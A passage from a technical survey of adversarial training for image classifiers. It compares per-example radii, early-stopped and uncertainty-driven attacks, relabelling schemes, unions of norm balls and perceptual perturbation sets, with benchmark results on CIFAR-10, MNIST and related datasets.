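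An example's radius can also grow too large. Suppose the true boundary is at 0 but the classifier puts it at −0.45. A positive example at 0.05 withstands every attack up to a radius of 0.5, so its radius can grow to ten times its distance from the true boundary. Training then teaches the classifier to keep labeling numbers between −0.45 and 0 as positive, which is the mistake that let the radius grow.

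An example keeps some protection when its radius shrinks. Points just inside the model boundary still have a high loss, so training continues to push the boundary away, and the radius can grow again. Max-margin training pushes the boundary away deliberately. But images that the network misclassifies without an attack get no adversarial training at all, in either instance-adaptive or max-margin training. Instance-adaptive training will usually keep shrinking their radii in the meantime, so each image starts with a small ball once the network learns to classify it correctly. A minimum radius limits this problem. Balaji and colleagues set a minimum of 4/255 on ImageNet, and Zhao and colleagues' budgets never fall below that value either.

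The effect of the warm-up suggests that the problem is real. When Balaji and colleagues trained the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 without it, clean accuracy rose from 87.26% to 89.62%, and accuracy under 1,000-step PGD fell from 41.16% to 38.08%. The distances to the true boundary are the same in both runs, so if the algorithm measured them well, changing the first five epochs of training should matter less.

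The calibration network only partly avoids the circularity. Its final layers learn from unaltered images, but they use features that the robust network learned from adversarial examples. If those features omit a detail that distinguishes a bird from a deer, the calibration network can't use that detail either. A fully separate network would avoid this dependence, but ordinary networks change their answers under perturbations that people can't see, so it could also shrink the radius wrongly.

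Li and Spratling (2025), in *Robust shortcut and disordered robustness*, measured how misleading a failed attack can be. They took an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, found a PGD perturbation for each training image, and scaled it up or down to find where the prediction changed. The prediction changed within the training budget for about 20% of the images, and within a third of the budget for about 5%. For around half, it stayed the same at double the budget. For about 14%, no amount of scaling changed the prediction, even at roughly 30 times the budget, where people could hardly recognize the images or could see nothing meaningful in them. The network sometimes became more confident as the image became harder to recognize.

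For those images, we can learn almost nothing about the true boundary from the distance to the model boundary along this direction. Max-margin training searches in the same way and would reach its maximum without finding a boundary. Li and Spratling therefore object to giving larger perturbations to images that are hard to attack, because the network is already too insensitive around them. Tramèr and colleagues found this excessive invariance on MNIST, and a larger radius would probably strengthen it.

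They propose the reverse, keeping the same radius for every image but adding a penalty to the training loss for changes in the network's outputs. The penalty is largest for the images whose loss rises most under attack. With WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 53.42% to 56.54%, while clean accuracy hardly changed (85.90% to 86.02%). Part of the gain comes from also perturbing the network's weights during training, which by itself reaches 54.04%. Emphasizing vulnerable images does not guarantee an improvement. GAIRAT, an earlier method that gives more weight to images near the model boundary, reaches only 40.30% in the same comparison.

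Zhao and colleagues found that hard images should get less perturbation, while Li and Spratling found that they should get more protection. The two results may be compatible, because "hard" refers to different images in each. In the 2026 experiment, the network misclassified most of the low-confidence images before any attack, and strongly perturbing an image it hasn't learned yet may teach it little. The network classifies many vulnerable images correctly until someone attacks them. For these, a smaller radius gives up robustness that the network might have learned.

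### What stronger attacks found

The early papers tested their networks mainly with PGD, and AutoAttack appeared only in 2020. Ding and colleagues claimed that max-margin training gave higher robust accuracy on average over a range of radii and matched the best fixed-radius networks. Fakorede and colleagues later reported that it failed to improve on standard adversarial training under AutoAttack. This result doesn't refute the earlier claim, since a network can do well on that average without being the best at 8/255, the standard radius. But it removes the reason to use the method at that radius.

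The most striking early figure belongs to customized training. Cheng and colleagues reported 73.16% robust accuracy under PGD for a WideResNet on CIFAR-10. That almost equals the record network's accuracy under AutoAttack, and it is 15 points above that of the best network without extra images. (The paper's text puts the clean accuracy of this WideResNet at 93.48%, while its table gives 89.61%.)

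Cheng and colleagues' results for a smaller network, VGG-16, give reason to doubt the PGD figures. With their method, its accuracy was 75.54% under 100-step PGD but 51.81% under 100-step C&W. With standard adversarial training, the figures were 36.36% and 37.89%. The 24-point gap suggests that PGD was failing to find adversarial perturbations that exist. Separate radii alone raised PGD accuracy by only about two points, and most of the suspicious gain appeared when they were combined with softened labels.

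Softened labels can mislead PGD. *Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022) found that a network trained with single-step attacks, large random starting noise and softened labels looked robust to PGD when it wasn't. The effect was much weaker after multi-step training, which customized training uses, so this may not be the explanation. Cheng and colleagues' network also resisted attacks transferred from ordinary networks well, but they didn't report an AutoAttack result, and until someone does, 73% is best treated as unconfirmed.

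The 2026 method shows the same discrepancy on a smaller scale. This table compares it with TDAT, the earlier single-step method that it builds on:

| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Clean | 50-step PGD | C&W | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TDAT | 82.46% | 55.41% | 49.99% | 48.06% |
| Confidence-ranked budgets (full method) | 82.67% | 59.33% | 49.86% | 48.08% |

The lead of almost four points under PGD shrinks to 0.02 points under AutoAttack. On CIFAR-100 the full method is 0.07 points behind TDAT under AutoAttack, and on Tiny ImageNet it is 0.21 points ahead. Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference between PGD and C&W to sharper class boundaries. These make it harder to push an image towards wrong classes in general, but may expose an easier path to one particular class. The lower figures are the better measure of robustness because an attacker needs only one such path.

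The calibration network has the best-documented gains. Yang and Xu added it to standard adversarial training, to TRADES and to a related method called MART, on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Clean accuracy rose in all six comparisons, by 1.1 to 3.7 points, while the change in robust accuracy under AutoAttack ranged from −0.2 to +1.2 points. This supports the more modest of the two hopes for separate radii, that they recover some clean accuracy with little or no loss of robustness.

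LAS-AT achieves a larger gain under AutoAttack by training a second network to choose the attack settings for each image, including its radius. In a comparison by Li and Spratling that added weight perturbation to both methods, LAS-AT reaches 87.74% clean and 55.52% robust accuracy, against 85.57% and 54.04% for standard adversarial training. The second network is trained to make the attack as damaging as possible, and nothing in that goal keeps the perturbation inside the true boundary. The improvement is evidence that varying the attack between images helps a network learn, but it doesn't show that the chosen radii fit the labels.

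## Stopping at the boundary or changing the label

Giving each image its own radius is one way to keep training examples from crossing into another class. Several methods instead keep one radius for all images, often a larger one than usual. They either train the network on a different point inside the ball by changing where the search stops, or change the label it learns there, because a point beyond the true boundary may need a different one.

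### Climbing uncertainty instead of loss

PGD climbs the loss for the original label, which keeps rising after the perturbation has crossed the model boundary. Pagliardini and colleagues climb the model's uncertainty instead, measured by the entropy of its predicted probabilities p_c:

H = −Σ p_c ln p_c.

Entropy is zero when one class has a probability of 1 and highest when all classes are equally likely. Apart from the quantity it climbs, the update is the same as in PGD:

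δ_(t+1) = clip(δ_t + α · sign(∇_x H(f_θ(x + δ_t))), −ε, ε).

Suppose inputs are single numbers, and a model gives input x a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−10x)) of being positive, so its boundary is at 0. The table shows the loss and the entropy as a positive example at 0.2 moves left.

| Input | Probability of "positive" | Loss for the label "positive" | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0.37 |
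| 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.58 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| −0.1 | 0.27 | 1.31 | 0.58 |
| −0.2 | 0.12 | 2.13 | 0.37 |

With a radius of 0.4 and four steps of 0.1, PGD ends at −0.2, well inside the negative class. The entropy search reaches 0 after two steps and stays there because the gradient of the entropy is zero at that point. In practice, it stays within about one step of the boundary, so the large radius does no harm here.

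The search doesn't use the label, but the network still trains on the perturbed input with the original label. If the model misclassifies an image before any perturbation, the search approaches the boundary from the wrong side, so it tends to make that image easier to classify correctly.

Each image gets a random number of search steps, so the perturbed examples spread out between their starting points and the boundary. Max-margin training lacks this feature, so it can leave the boundary off-centre. Pagliardini and colleagues prove, for two clusters on a line with means μ₁ and μ₂, that random stopping draws the boundary to the middle. They assume that each update moves the boundary ω by a fraction η of the way towards a random point between the two perturbed examples. On average, each perturbed example lies halfway between its cluster's mean and ω, so the expected new boundary is

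(1 − η/2) ω + (η/2) (μ₁ + μ₂)/2.

With means at −0.05 and 0.05, a boundary at 0.03 and η = 0.2, one update moves the boundary to 0.027 on average, and later updates keep moving it closer to 0. This result depends largely on the assumption that the boundary moves to a point between two examples, which may not hold for a deep network.

Entropy also marks the boundary less reliably when there are more than two classes. Two classes tied at 0.5 give an entropy of 0.69, but probabilities of 0.3 for the correct class and 0.4 and 0.3 for two wrong ones give 1.09. The search can therefore cross the boundary to reach a point where the probability is spread over more classes.

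### Results for uncertainty-driven training

Pagliardini and colleagues tested their networks with AutoAttack. The table compares their method with PGD training, each at the settings that gave it the best average robustness to l_∞ attacks. On both CIFAR-10 and SVHN, the two l_∞ attacks have radii of 0.01 and 0.03, and the l_2 attack has a radius of 0.5. On Fashion-MNIST, the l_∞ radii are 0.05 and 0.2, and the l_2 radius is 1.5.

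| Dataset | Training method and radius | Smaller l_∞ attack | Larger l_∞ attack | l_2 attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, no augmentation | PGD, 0.02 | 62.7% | 31.2% | 47.4% |
| | Uncertainty, 0.06 | 64.2% | 33.4% | 50.1% |
| CIFAR-10, with augmentation | PGD, 0.03 | 72.9% | 47.6% | 58.5% |
| | Uncertainty, 0.08 | 76.9% | 37.1% | 59.5% |
| SVHN | PGD, 0.04 | 75.7% | 43.3% | 30.5% |
| | Uncertainty, 0.04 | 79.3% | 39.7% | 33.4% |
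| Fashion-MNIST | PGD, 0.2 | 73.9% | 58.3% | 2.8% |
| | Uncertainty, 0.5 | 74.9% | 49.6% | 27.5% |

The uncertainty-driven networks do better against small l_∞ perturbations and l_2 attacks, but worse against large l_∞ perturbations, except on CIFAR-10 without data augmentation (random changes to the training images, such as flips and crops). Most practical recipes use augmentation. With it, the new method is 10.5 points less accurate than PGD training at 0.03, close to the standard radius, but its clean accuracy is 87.5% rather than 83.8%. PGD training at a smaller radius would also improve accuracy on clean images and against small attacks. Because the augmented comparison includes only one PGD radius, it does not show how much of the gain comes from the entropy search.

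The Fashion-MNIST result supports the argument about large radii. The network trained at a radius of 0.5, where the label assumption clearly fails, kept 82.3% clean accuracy, compared with 78.9% for PGD training at 0.2.

When data are scarce, the method can improve clean accuracy over ordinary training. Pagliardini and colleagues trained on 5% of CIFAR-10 and perturbed the network's internal features instead of the pixels. Clean accuracy was 52.5%, compared with 48.2% for ordinary training and 37.3% for PGD.

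### Friendly adversarial training

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*, keep climbing the loss but stop soon after the model makes a mistake. Their friendly adversarial training looks for the perturbation with the lowest loss among those that the model misclassifies with a chosen confidence:

minimize over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε: L(f_θ(x + δ), y) subject to L(f_θ(x + δ), y) − min over y′ of L(f_θ(x + δ), y′) ≥ ρ.

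With cross-entropy, the condition means the model's predicted class must be at least e^ρ times as probable as the original label. If no perturbation meets this condition, the method trains on the one with the highest loss, as usual. In practice, the trainer runs PGD and checks the prediction at each step. Once the model misclassifies the example, PGD takes τ more steps and stops. Setting τ to the full number of steps gives standard PGD training.

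The earlier examples were at −0.05 and 0.05, with a boundary at 0, a radius of 0.1 and steps of 0.02. PGD moves the positive example to −0.05 and the negative one to 0.05. With τ = 0, the positive example moves through 0.03 and 0.01 and stops at −0.01, while the negative example stops at 0.01. The two examples still swap sides, but they end up 0.02 apart instead of 0.1, so their conflicting labels disturb the boundary less.

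The main argument for stopping early is that a perturbation just past the boundary adds as much to robust error as one far beyond it. Zhang, Xu and colleagues prove that their loss is also an upper bound on robust error and is tighter than the bound behind TRADES.

They also argue that the classes may mix harmfully inside the network even if the images themselves stay apart, which would fit the finding that CIFAR-10 balls don't overlap. They plotted the output of an intermediate layer in a small network trained on two CIFAR-10 classes. Full PGD examples from the two classes were heavily mixed there, while friendly examples were mostly separate. This is suggestive, but a successful attack has to make one class resemble another somewhere in the network, whether or not the true label has changed.

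Early stopping saves computation, especially at first, when a few steps are enough to fool the network. As the network becomes more robust, the search needs more steps, so training gets harder without needing a preset schedule. In the experiments, raising τ beyond about 2 kept lowering clean accuracy but hardly increased robustness.

### What AutoAttack found about friendly training

Zhang, Xu and colleagues found that, at 8/255, combining their method with TRADES raised a WideResNet's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 84.92% to 86.60%, while accuracy under the C&W attack barely changed (54.47% to 54.29%). They also found that, with friendly training alone on a slightly smaller network, increasing the training radius from 8/255 to 16/255 raised accuracy under 20-step PGD from 46.13% to 49.86%.

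AutoAttack supports the first result better than the second. The following comparison is from *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, by Addepalli, Jain and colleagues. GAMA is a strong gradient-based attack.

| Training | Clean | AutoAttack, 8/255 | GAMA, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD at 8/255 | 81.12% | 48.58% | 15.77% |
| Friendly at 8/255 | 84.36% | 48.14% | 15.18% |
| PGD at 16/255 | 64.93% | 46.21% | 26.73% |
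| Friendly at 16/255 | 75.27% | 47.34% | 22.93% |

At the standard radius, friendly training gains 3.2 points of clean accuracy and loses 0.4 points of robustness. Doubling its training radius does not improve robustness at 8/255 here, but it helps against the larger attack. Friendly training also avoids much of the collapse in clean accuracy at 16/255, but its accuracy under GAMA is almost four points lower.

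Li and Spratling report a much worse result for friendly training in their 2025 comparison. With WideResNet-34-10, it has 87.97% clean accuracy but only 47.48% under AutoAttack, about six points below standard adversarial training. They take this as evidence that weakening the attack on vulnerable images is the wrong strategy. But they took the friendly result from earlier work, so differences in settings may account for part of the gap. The four-row comparison shows that the drop in robust accuracy can be much smaller.

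### Perturbations that cross the true boundary

*Calibrated Adversarial Training* (Huang, Menkovski and colleagues, 2021) addresses the true boundary directly, which entropy and early stopping do not. It splits the training loss at that boundary and treats the part beyond it as training on wrong labels.

Huang and colleagues therefore define a calibrated robust error, which counts an example as an error if some input in its ball makes the model disagree with the oracle. In the earlier dataset of 100 examples, the threshold on the true boundary has a robust error of 10% by the original labels but a calibrated error of zero. They also prove that the calibrated error is never smaller than the usual one, but their proof has to exclude cases like this threshold, where the model boundary coincides with the true one.

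To reduce calibrated error, the method shrinks the perturbation pixel by pixel. Giving each perturbed image its true label, or skipping it if the label has changed, would be more direct, but both require the oracle. A small extra network produces a mask with values between 0 and 1, and the trainer multiplies the perturbation by it. If the attack raises a pixel by 8 grey levels and the mask is 0.25 there, the pixel rises by 2. The extra network learns to keep the classifier's output close to its output under the full attack and to keep the loss for the original label low. As in TRADES, the classifier's own output on the unaltered image then replaces the dataset's label as the target.

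The mask's second goal is used in place of the oracle, but it depends only on whether the classifier still favours the original label. On MNIST, the masks suppressed changes to the digit and allowed changes to the background. That protects existing strokes, but an attacker can also create a new digit by drawing strokes on the background, as Tramèr and colleagues did.

Huang and colleagues tested two versions on CIFAR-10 with a small ResNet. Compared with standard adversarial training, the version that trains on PGD attacks raised accuracy under 20-step PGD from 52.9% to 55.6% but left accuracy under C&W almost unchanged, at 50.8% instead of 50.9%. The version that trains on C&W attacks beat standard adversarial training on both, with 55.3% and 51.3%, and gained about a point under Square Attack. On a larger network, it gained 1.8 points under C&W and 1.7 under Square Attack. Some of the improvement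 therefore holds under attacks other than PGD, but the paper has no AutoAttack results.

### Labels from an ordinary network

In *Reducing Excessive Margin to Achieve a Better Accuracy vs. Robustness Trade-Off*, Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2022) change the label, but at a point outside the usual ball. They found that adversarial training pushes the model boundary farther away than necessary along some directions, which lowers clean accuracy. They measured this along perturbations that PGD finds on an ordinarily trained network, whereas Li and Spratling's excessive margins lie along attacks on the robust network itself.

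Helper-based training adds a third term to the two in TRADES. It doubles each adversarial perturbation δ and trains the network to give x + 2δ the label that an ordinary network gives x + δ. If δ fools the ordinary network, this "helper" example has a different label from the original image x and limits how far the boundary can move.

Suppose a positive example lies at 0.05, the true boundary is at 0, and the robust network's boundary has moved to −0.45. With a radius of 0.1, the perturbed example lies at −0.05 and the helper at −0.15. An ordinary network with its boundary near 0 labels the perturbed example negative, so the helper gets the label "negative", and training on it moves the robust network's boundary back toward 0. The TRADES term still penalizes different predictions at −0.05 and 0.05, so the boundary should end up between −0.15 and −0.05, which is still on the wrong side of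 0 but much closer to it.

The code repository *Helper-based Adversarial Training* (2022) lists 84.90% clean and 49.08% robust accuracy at 8/255 for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. If the robust accuracy was measured with AutoAttack, both figures are slightly higher than those for friendly training at 8/255, although the training recipes may differ.

*Towards the Desirable Decision Boundary by Moderate-Margin Adversarial Training* (2022) also reports excessive margins and uses a teacher network to moderate them. *Robust Alignment* (2026) describes existing methods as divided over whether to give examples near the boundary more or less weight in training, and counts helper-based training among those that give them less weight.

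### Mixed labels at larger radii

Another option is to soften the label instead of replacing it. A picture of a frog might have a training target of 90% "frog", with the other 10% spread over the remaining classes or taken from the predictions of a slowly averaged copy of the network. This reduces the penalty for predicting another class, but the original class still has the highest target probability throughout the ball.

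Addepalli and colleagues change the target according to the perturbation. Their oracle-aligned training aims for robustness to perturbations of up to 16/255 on CIFAR-10, some of which visibly alter the object. In one of their examples, an attacked frog looks partly like a deer. Ideally, a model should change its answer exactly when people would change theirs. If people couldn't name the object, any answer is acceptable.

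The training radius grows gradually towards its maximum, and up to three quarters of that maximum the method works much like TRADES. Beyond that it alternates between two kinds of step:

- For perturbations that may change the label, the trainer runs an attack at a reference radius at least as large as the maximum, giving δ̂, and clips the result to the current radius, giving δ̃. The network learns to match the mixture α f_θ(x) + (1 − α) f_θ(x + δ̂) at x + δ̃.
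- For perturbations that should preserve the label, the attack raises the loss while keeping the image similar to the original under LPIPS, a similarity measure based on a network's internal features. The network learns to match its output on the unaltered image.

Suppose the network gives the original image probabilities of 0.9 for "frog" and 0.05 for "deer", and gives the more strongly perturbed image 0.3 and 0.6. With α = 0.8, the target is 0.78 for "frog" and 0.16 for "deer", so the network learns to become less confident as the image starts to change.

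The larger perturbation can serve as a guide because attacks on a robust network tend to add features of the new class that people also recognize. LPIPS needs a robust network for a similar reason. Addepalli and colleagues found that the usual version, based on an ordinary AlexNet, could not distinguish label-changing perturbations from harmless ones, while a version based on an adversarially trained network could.

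They report better results than TRADES and PGD training at both 8/255 and 16/255. The results at 16/255 are harder to interpret because a strong gradient attack may change the true label, so they use gradient-free attacks, such as Square Attack, to estimate robustness to label-preserving changes. A standard PGD network trained at 16/255 has an accuracy at that radius of 32.25% under Square Attack and 26.73% under GAMA. The difference may arise because GAMA changes some true labels, because Square Attack is a weaker search, or both.

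### When the model boundary is in the wrong place

None of these methods has access to the true boundary, so each depends on a substitute. The table shows a positive example under each of two errors described earlier. In the first, the true boundary is at 0 and the example is at 0.5, but the model wrongly labels everything from 0.1 to 0.45 negative. In the second, the example is at 0.05 and the model's boundary has moved past the true one to −0.45.

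| Method | Model boundary too close to the example | Model boundary beyond the true one |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty-driven | trains up to the boundary with the right label, so the error shrinks gradually | trains on negative inputs as positive, up to the radius or the model boundary |
| Friendly | trains just past the boundary with the right label, so the error shrinks gradually | finds no mistake within a radius of 0.1 and behaves like standard PGD training |
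| Calibrated | the high loss leads the mask to shrink a useful perturbation | the low loss lets the harmful perturbation through |
| Helper-based | corrects the error inside the ball, but an ordinary network may preserve it farther out | an ordinary network can pull the boundary back |
| Oracle-aligned | the mixed target partly accepts the model's mistake | the mixed target stays positive and reinforces the mistake |

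When the decision boundary is too close to an example, uncertainty-driven and friendly training still produce a correctly labelled training point at or near the error. This avoids a weakness of adaptive radii. Standard PGD training would correct a wider strip at once, which may help explain its advantage against large l_∞ attacks.

A boundary that is too far away is the harder case. Training examples of the other class can pull it back, as they did in the Narrow Corridor experiment. Without such examples, a large radius makes uncertainty-driven training worse. At a radius of 0.5, the search can reach −0.45, so the network may be trained on a wide range of negative inputs labelled as positive. Invariance adversarial examples cause the same problem. If a network ignores a new stroke that turns one digit into another, the stroke raises neither its entropy nor its loss, so it does not make friendly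 training stop.

Helper-based training can correct this error because a second network labels the helper examples. But ordinary networks are easy to fool, so the second network will mislabel some of them. Helper examples can lie up to 2ε from the original image, so most of the damage from wrong labels should fall outside the ball that standard tests cover.

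## Perturbation sets other than a single norm ball

Changing the radius, the stopping point or the label does not change the ball's shape. Raising every colour value in a photograph of a cat by 20 grey levels makes the cat slightly brighter but puts the image far outside the l_∞ ball of radius 8/255, while a pattern of 8-level changes that gives the cat some features of a dog stays inside. Tramèr and colleagues argued that if a distance ranks images differently from people, no radius can correct it, even one chosen separately for each image. Other researchers have therefore replaced the ball with sets of a different shape. Training still gives every point in the set the original label, so each new set needs its own justification for assuming that label is correct throughout.

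### Why protection under one norm may not carry over

The smallest change from a single ball is a union of several, for example an l_∞ ball, an l_2 ball and an l_1 ball around the same image, each with its own radius. The attacker may use any perturbation in at least one of them. In *Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p ≥ 1*, Croce and Hein (2019) chose radii for which no ball contains another. On CIFAR-10 these were 2/255 under l_∞, 0.1 under l_2 and 2 under l_1. The l_∞ ball allows every colour value to change by 2 grey levels, which gives an l_1 size of about 24, twelve times the l_1 radius. An l_1 attacker can instead change two colour values from 0 to 255, which is far outside the l_∞ ball.

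Croce and Hein attacked ordinary networks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, German traffic signs and CIFAR-10, and checked whether the perturbations found under one norm also lay in the other norms' balls. On every dataset, none of the l_1 perturbations lay in the l_∞ ball, or vice versa. All of the l_2 perturbations lay in the l_∞ ball on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, but only 16% did on CIFAR-10 and 0.3% on traffic signs. Most of the l_1 ball's volume is inside the l_∞ ball, but this doesn't predict whether adversarial perturbations overlap, because attackers look for the damaging extremes, which lie in different places in each ball.

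A network can therefore learn to resist one kind of perturbation but remain vulnerable to another. On traffic signs, l_∞ training cut the error under l_∞ attacks from 71.1% to 31.7%, but the error under l_1 attacks rose from 60.5% to 64.0%. On CIFAR-10, however, l_∞ training also cut the error under l_1 attacks, from 61.0% to 39.6%.

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, prove that robustness to l_∞ attacks and robustness to l_1 attacks can be mutually exclusive. They use the distribution from Tsipras and colleagues, which had one strong value and 400 weak ones in the earlier example. The l_∞ attacker in that example could reverse only the weak values. An l_1 attacker with a budget of 2 can flip the strong value but lower the average of the weak ones only from 0.1 to 0.095.

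| Classifier uses | Accuracy under l_∞ attack | Accuracy under l_1 attack |
|---|---|---|
| the strong value only | 90% | 0% |
| the weak values only | about 2% | about 97% |

No classifier averages more than 50% accuracy over the two attacks, and one that always gives the same answer reaches 50%. Like the earlier proofs of a trade-off, this result assumes that the perturbation leaves the true label unchanged. If people judge the label by the strong value, flipping that value changes the true label, and an l_1 budget of 2 is too large.

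### Training against several norms

Tramèr and Boneh proposed two ways to train on a union of norm balls. Both run a separate attack for each norm. The "max" strategy trains on whichever perturbation has the highest loss, which matches an attacker who picks the best norm for each image. The "avg" strategy trains on all of them and minimizes the average loss across norms.

Tramèr and Boneh first had to modify the l_1 attack, because the steepest l_1 step changes only the colour value with the largest gradient. Their version spreads each step over a chosen fraction of the colour values, those with the largest gradients, and skips any value already at the end of its range.

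*Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, by Maini, Wong and Kolter, merges the separate attacks into one. Their method, multi steepest descent, does the following at each step:

1. It computes the gradient of the loss at the current perturbation.
2. From there it takes one l_∞ step, one l_2 step and one l_1 step, and returns each result to its own ball.
3. It keeps whichever of the three has the highest loss and continues from that point.

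The search can therefore begin with a few large changes and switch to many small ones if those do more damage. Separate attacks can't switch, because each stays in its own ball throughout. One step of the merged search takes about 4 passes (three forward and one backward), compared with 6 for one step of each of three separate attacks and 2 for one step of a single attack.

The CIFAR-10 comparison used a ResNet-18 and perturbation radii of 0.03 under l_∞, 0.5 under l_2 and 12 under l_1. The last column gives the share of 1,000 test images that were still classified correctly under every attack.

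| Training | Clean | l_∞ | l_2 | l_1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l_∞ only | 83.3% | 50.7% | 57.3% | 16.0% | 15.6% |
| l_2 only | 90.2% | 28.3% | 61.6% | 46.6% | 27.5% |
| Max | 81.0% | 44.9% | 61.7% | 39.4% | 34.9% |
| Avg | 84.6% | 42.5% | 65.0% | 54.0% | 40.6% |
| Multi steepest descent | 81.1% | 48.0% | 64.3% | 53.0% | 47.0% |

Compared with l_∞ training, multi steepest descent lowers clean accuracy by 2.2 points and l_∞ robustness by 2.7 points, but triples accuracy against the union. That is a good tradeoff for anyone who expects all three attacks. The max and avg strategies are less predictable. Their order reversed on MNIST, where max reached 42.1% and avg 34.9%, compared with 58.4% for multi steepest descent. They were also hard to tune. On MNIST, max exceeded 40% accuracy in only a tenth of the settings tried, while multi steepest descent exceeded 50% accuracy in about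 40% of them.

### What a union costs

Tramèr and Boneh measured how much robustness is lost by training one network against two kinds of perturbation instead of training a separate network for each. On CIFAR-10, a network trained only on l_∞ perturbations of up to 4/255 withstood 71.0% of l_∞ attacks, and one trained only on l_1 perturbations withstood 66.2% of l_1 attacks. A single network that matched both could score at most 66.2% against the union of the two perturbation sets, and the best jointly trained network scored 61.1%. Both jointly trained networks had 100% training accuracy, so much of the shortfall appears only on new images, as it does in training with a single norm.

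On MNIST, part of the trouble is that networks learn to resist l_∞ attacks by ignoring any pixel value below about ε in the first layer, much like the thresholding defences described earlier. An l_1 or l_2 attack can push an empty pixel over the threshold, but PGD fails to find such attacks because the gradient at 0 is zero, so the network looks robust. Attacks that don't use gradients can break it, and Tramèr and Boneh's jointly trained MNIST network kept only about half of its accuracy once they added such attacks to the evaluation. Here, training against multi-step PGD produced the false robustness that single-step training is known for.

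An attacker can also combine perturbations instead of choosing one. Tramèr and Boneh let the attacker use part of each budget, with the fractions adding up to one, for example half of the allowed rotation and half of the allowed l_∞ change. The accuracy of a CIFAR-10 network trained on both kinds fell from 65.7% against the union to 56.0% against mixtures. Mixing l_∞ and l_1 perturbations lowered accuracy less, from 61.1% to 58.0%. Against a linear classifier, mixing these two wouldn't help the attacker, because the damage from each is proportional to the budget used. The mixture's damage is then a weighted average of what the two would do at full budget, which can't exceed the larger of them. This argument doesn't apply to rotations.

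Croce and Hein turned the same property into a guarantee. A network with ReLUs is exactly linear within certain regions of the input space. If the l_1 and l_∞ balls around an image both lie in one region and the answer is correct throughout both, it is also correct for every weighted average of their points. These averages include an l_2 ball of radius about √(ε_1 ε_∞), or 0.125 for the CIFAR-10 radii. Their training method enlarges the regions, and it gave the first useful guarantees for all l_p norms with p ≥ 1. On CIFAR-10, the guarantees covered 35.4% of the test images, but clean accuracy was 53.0%, compared with 76.7% for an ordinary network of the same small design.

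Whoever picks the radii for a union must ensure that the label assumption holds for every ball, since one oversized ball breaks it. The MNIST experiments in both papers on joint training used an l_1 radius of 10 and an l_∞ radius of 0.3. Goodfellow's list of close pairs contains a 7 and a 9 that are 19.9 apart in l_1, so the l_1 balls around these two digits overlap and no classifier can be robust on both. Tramèr and colleagues found that the l_∞ radius is also too large for many digits. Some of the accuracy lost on MNIST must therefore come from the choice of perturbation sets.

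### Perceptual balls

A perceptual ball keeps the idea of a radius but measures distance in a network's features instead of pixels. The usual distance is LPIPS, the similarity measure that Addepalli and colleagues used in oracle-aligned training. To compare two images, a program runs both through a fixed image classifier and records the activations of several layers. It rescales them so that no layer or strong activation dominates, and joins them into one long vector φ. The distance is then

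d(x, x̃) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x̃)‖₂.

A small shift in hue or a slight warp can greatly change thousands of pixel values but hardly change φ. Such images lie in the ball even though they are far from x under l_∞. The attack is harder to run because no formula gives the nearest point inside the ball, whereas clipping does for l_∞. Each correction to bring the image back inside the ball requires more passes through the feature network.

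Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2021) introduced training on such balls in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*. They tested the networks on attacks they hadn't used in training, including l_∞ and l_2 perturbations, recolouring and small spatial distortions. When an attacker could choose the most effective of five attacks for each image, the perceptually trained networks were more than twice as accurate as those trained with the next best method.

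Researchers disagree about how far this counts as robustness to unknown attacks. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal, in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, point out that the perceptual attack was the strongest tested and that its ball contains a large portion of the other attacks' sets. The network had trained on a set that includes many recoloured images, although it had not trained on recolouring specifically. They propose calling an attack unforeseen only if its set strictly contains the set used in training.

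Under that definition, a low training loss is little evidence of a low loss on the larger set unless something connects the two. Dai and colleagues connect them through the network's features. They define the variation of a set as the largest distance between the features of any two points in it, averaged over the data. If the last layers turn small feature differences into small loss differences, low variation on the larger set limits how much the loss can rise there. Nobody can compute that variation during training, so they reduce the variation on the perturbation set used in training and assume that the larger set's variation falls too. The assumption fails if, for example, the set used in training contains only the unaltered image, because its variation is then zero for every network, however much the features change on nearby images.

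Adding this penalty to perceptual training raised robust accuracy against LPIPS attacks by 21%. But because it penalizes all variation in the features, it also discourages sensitivity to changes that matter. If the perceptual ball contains images of another class, the penalty makes excessive invariance worse.

Whether it does depends on the feature network, which in effect determines which images share a label. Laidlaw and colleagues checked their distance against people's judgements of whether a change was noticeable, not whether it changed the class. If the network barely responds to the stroke that turns a 3 into an 8, both digits fall in the same small ball. Addepalli and colleagues avoided the usual version of LPIPS for a similar reason.

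### Sets learned from observed variation

One can collect examples of harmless change and fit a perturbation set to them instead of choosing a distance. Wong and Kolter (2020) did this in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, using pairs (x, x̃) that show the same thing under different conditions, such as one room under two kinds of lighting or a CIFAR-10 image with and without blur.

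They fitted a conditional variational autoencoder, which consists of two networks trained together. An encoder looks at both images of a pair and summarizes the difference in a short vector z, called the latent code. A generator g receives x and z and tries to reproduce x̃. Training rewards accurate reproduction and also penalizes codes that stray far from a standard bell-shaped distribution around zero, so ordinary variations end up with short codes. The perturbation set is everything that the generator can produce from a short code:

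S(x) = { g(x, z) : ‖z‖₂ ≤ ε }.

This perturbation set is also a norm ball, but in the space of codes. To attack a classifier, PGD backpropagates the gradient through the generator to z, takes a step in z, and projects z back to the ball if it has left it. The radius can be chosen from data. If the encoder gives held-out pairs codes of norm up to 3, a radius of 3 covers those pairs, to the extent that the generator can reproduce the images. Wong and Kolter proved that when the autoencoder is trained well, the set nearly contains the observed variations and the model gives them reasonable probability. They then trained classifiers to resist image corruptions and lighting changes, and accuracy on unattacked data also improved.

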